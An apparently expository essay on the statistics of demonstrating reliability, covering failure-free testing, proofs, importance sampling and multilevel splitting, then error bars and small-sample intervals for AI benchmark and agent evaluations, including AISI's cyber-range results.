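Testing a system for 1,000 hours without a failure gives a 99% chance that it will survive another ten hours, but only a 50% chance that it will survive another 1,000 and a 0.1% chance that it will survive another million. An observer who starts with more confidence in the system can claim higher reliability, but almost all of the extra confidence comes from the prior belief. For example, claiming a median time to failure of a million hours after 1,000 hours of testing essentially requires believing that figure before testing began.

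The development process is another source of evidence. If a company's previous ten products all met the requirement, an observer with no other knowledge should expect the next one to meet it with probability 11/12, or about 92%. An 8% chance of missing the requirement is far too high for a nuclear reactor. The calculation also assumes that the new product is similar to the old ones, and nobody knows how to measure that similarity for software.

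A record of bugs found and fixed is of limited use for estimating a failure rate, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. Butler and Finelli describe a program whose failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet their requirement after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

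Separate teams can also write three versions of a program, with the system using the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, two of the three fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and joint failures were far more common than they would have been if failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are difficult for every programmer. Testing for independence at the required level would take as long as testing the whole system.

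Proofs offer a better solution, because they support the claim that a part never fails, rather than that it fails very rarely. Littlewood and Rushby applied this to a system with two channels, either of which can prevent an accident. Suppose the complex channel fails on 1 in 10,000 demands, and the other is so simple that proofs and reviews leave only a 1 in 1,000 chance that it contains any fault. The chance that both fail on a demand is then at most 1 in 10 million. Whether the simple channel is perfect does not depend on the demand, so the two probabilities can be multiplied even if some inputs are difficult. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes the formula as pure arithmetic that any engineer can do.

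The 1 in 1,000 figure is the weak point. A proof applies to a formal description of the program, which may differ from the running system, as it did for neural networks because of rounding. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody collects data on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false. Proofs are also only possible if the system is simple enough, so Johnson and Butler's *Design for Validation* advises engineers to plan for formal proof and reliability analysis during design.

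Engineers disagree about what to conclude. Some whom Littlewood and Strigini respect refuse to assign failure probabilities to design faults, which they consider a waste of resources and a temptation to self-delusion. Others defend certifying systems without the tests because the tests are impossible. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* places the international safety standard IEC 61508 between these positions, since it highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest safety level while recognising that such tests can hardly demonstrate very high reliability. I think Littlewood and Strigini are right that a calculation is useful even when it shows that the grounds for confidence are weak. They also deny having set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, on the reliability anyone can demonstrate, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence.

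### What an average hides

A failure rate does not show which inputs cause the failures. A system that fails on one input in 1,000 may fail occasionally for everyone, or always for the 0.1% of users who share some unusual feature.

If a fault affects 1% of one input's range, 298 random tests find it with about 95% probability, since 0.99^298 is about 0.05. If the failure occurs only when three independent inputs each fall in a particular 1% of their range, its probability is one in a million, and finding it with the same probability takes about 3 million tests. A run of 3,000 tests would almost certainly miss it. If that run found no failures, the resulting 95% upper limit of 0.001 on the failure rate would still be correct, but an attacker or an unusual customer could supply the failing combination every time.

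The tester can calculate a separate upper limit on the failure rate for each group of users. Showing a rate below 0.001 in each of 20 groups takes 3,000 tests without a failure per group, or 60,000 in total. But each limit has up to a 5% chance of being too low, so at least one of the 20 could easily be wrong. Keeping the chance of any such error to 5% takes about 6,000 tests per group.

### Importance sampling

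A tester who suspects where failures occur can test there more often and then correct the estimated failure rate. Suppose three inputs are each spread evenly between 0 and 1 in real use, and the system fails when all three exceed 0.99. If the tester draws all three from 0.9 to 1, the system fails on one test in 1,000. In real use, all three fall in that range once in 1,000 times, so the tester multiplies the observed rate by 0.001 and gets the true rate of one in a million. Finding the failure takes about 3,000 tests instead of 3 million.

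Importance sampling weights each failure by the input's probability in use divided by its probability in the test. This correction doesn't require smoothness, but it works only if the test can draw every input that causes a failure. If the test draws from only one corner of the input space, it misses any failures elsewhere, and the estimate doesn't show that they are missing.

It is safer to draw half the tests from the corner and half from the whole range. Finding the corner failure then takes about 6,000 tests. A failure in the corner has a weight of about 0.002, and one anywhere else has a weight of 2. A single unexpected failure outside the corner would raise the estimate by 0.0003, which is 300 times the rate from the corner. That estimate would be very uncertain, as it should be when the tester knew so little about the rest of the range.

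### Multilevel splitting

If the tester does not know where failures occur, a score that falls gradually towards failure can direct the sampling. Multilevel splitting breaks one rare event into several less rare ones:

1. The tester runs 1,000 random tests and keeps the 100 with the lowest scores. The highest score among them becomes the first level, which a random test reaches with a probability of about 0.1.
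2. The tester makes 1,000 new tests from those 100 by changing them at random in a way that keeps them below the level and preserves their relative probabilities. In a simulation that runs over time, the tester can instead save the state at the moment the score crosses the level and restart from there with new random events.
3. The tester again keeps the lowest 100, and repeats the process until the tests reach failure.

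If this takes six rounds, each with a probability of 0.1, the estimated failure rate is 0.1^6, or one in a million. If the new tests are independent, the 6,000 runs give a typical relative error of about 23%. Ordinary sampling would need 18.5 million runs to get the same error. In practice the copies resemble their parents, so the tests are not independent and the error is larger than 23%.

The method relies entirely on the score to find failures. The boiler above had a score of 40 − 30u at heater setting u, but overheated in standby. Suppose standby now applies only to settings below 0.000001. The 100 lowest scores in the first round come from settings above about 0.9, and later rounds move still further from the failure, as the hill-climbing search did. If a tester repeated the study millions of times, a few runs would happen to sample standby in the first round, but nearly all would report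 no failures.

An ordinary run of 1,000 tests would almost certainly miss the failure too, but it would show only that the failure rate is below 0.003. A tester who sees no low scores in multilevel splitting might be tempted to claim a much lower rate. If the score is only pass or fail, there are no intermediate levels, so splitting has no advantage over ordinary sampling.

A tester who knows about the jump can solve the problem. If the code contains the standby threshold, the tester can use the setting itself as the score, with levels at 0.1, 0.01 and so on, and reach the failure in six levels.

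### Error bars for AI evaluations

A benchmark for a language model is a sample of questions, so the same formulas apply to its score. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions as random draws from a much larger population. NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes accuracy on the benchmark's questions from accuracy on the wider set of similar questions, and the two need different error bars.

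A model's score can vary between runs on the same questions. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran 12 set-ups of coding agents, which are models that use software tools, ten times each on the same 500 programming tasks. Each set-up's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, so a reported gain of two or three points from single runs may be noise. Scores still varied at temperature zero, the setting for greedy decoding.

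One agent solved 34.4% of tasks on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. The binomial formula with 500 tasks gives 2.1 points, which is larger because it also includes variation from the choice of tasks. Averaging many runs would eliminate the run-to-run variation but leave about 1.5 points from the choice of tasks, since 1.5² + 1.5² is about 2.1².

The same agent solved 52.9% of tasks at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% in all five. If every task had the average 34.4% chance of success, these figures would be 88% and 0.5%. Its failures are therefore concentrated on particular tasks, which the average doesn't show.

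Miller calculates that when questions' success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, asking each question four times halves the variance of the score, but no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two thirds. The tester has to average the answers to each question first, because counting four answers as four independent questions would make the error bars too narrow. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) reduces the number of repeats needed by assuming that the tasks' success rates follow a common distribution. In one group of questions, its estimates from five trials per task closely tracked those from 80.

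Related questions cause a similar problem. Reading tests often ask many questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get them all wrong. On the reading test DROP, which has 9,622 questions on 588 passages, Miller found a standard error of 1.34 when he accounted for the grouping of questions by passage and 0.44 when he did not. If answers within a group always agreed, each group would count as a single observation. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) notes that the tasks the research organisation METR uses to measure AI progress fall into 79 families, so the same caution applies.

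When two models answer the same questions, the tester should compare them question by question, because both tend to do worse on the same questions. If their scores have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, this halves the variance of the difference. Miller's formula gives this reduction of one half, although his worked example gives one third.

Small differences take many runs to detect. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), Bjarnason and colleagues calculated that detecting a two-point gain takes about 9 runs and a one-point gain about 36. Newer models also vary between runs. *EvoWeb* (2026), which tests agents on changing web applications, ran several agents three times each. The grades of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 differed by 0.001, but each model's grade varied by about 0.025 between runs.

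### Three of ten and six of ten

The standard error formula is unreliable for small samples. If a model answers all 20 questions correctly, the formula gives a standard error of zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated many evaluations and found that nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, even with 100 questions.

The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities instead. Its lower end is the success rate at which a result at least as high as the observed one has a 2.5% chance, and its upper end is the rate at which a result at least as low has a 2.5% chance. For 20 correct answers out of 20, it runs from 83% to 100%. Bowyer and colleagues prefer a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, because the exact one is usually wider than necessary. For an observed share s and z = 1.96, the Wilson interval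 is

(s + z²/(2n) ± z√(s(1 − s)/n + z²/(4n²))) / (1 + z²/n).

In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) report *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* stated that this Anthropic model had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later checkpoint (saved version) of the same model had completed it in 6 of 10.

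| Result | Exact 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% | 11% to 60% |
| 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% | 31% to 83% |

The intervals overlap widely. That does not rule out a real difference, but a direct comparison is also inconclusive. If the two checkpoints were equally capable and had nine successes between them, their counts would differ by at least three about 37% of the time. AISI would need about 40 attempts with each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference if the true success rates were 30% and 60%.

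The newer checkpoint also completed a second simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before, and this is further evidence of improvement. The earlier checkpoint's 3 successes in 10 attempts on the first network prove that it could carry out the whole attack, but how often it would succeed remains uncertain. Counting completed steps, of which the earlier checkpoint averaged 22 out of 32, uses more of the evidence than counting complete attacks. AISI's chart of these steps shades the range from the worst run to the best, which tends to widen as the number of runs grows, whereas a confidence interval narrows.

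AISI also estimates the length of task that each model can complete 80% of the time, resampling both tasks and runs to get the error bars. Only six of its tasks take a human expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. If those six were a random sample of similar tasks, the 95% upper limit on the share of such tasks the model cannot solve would still be 39%. Lowering that limit would require more tasks rather than more attempts at the same six.
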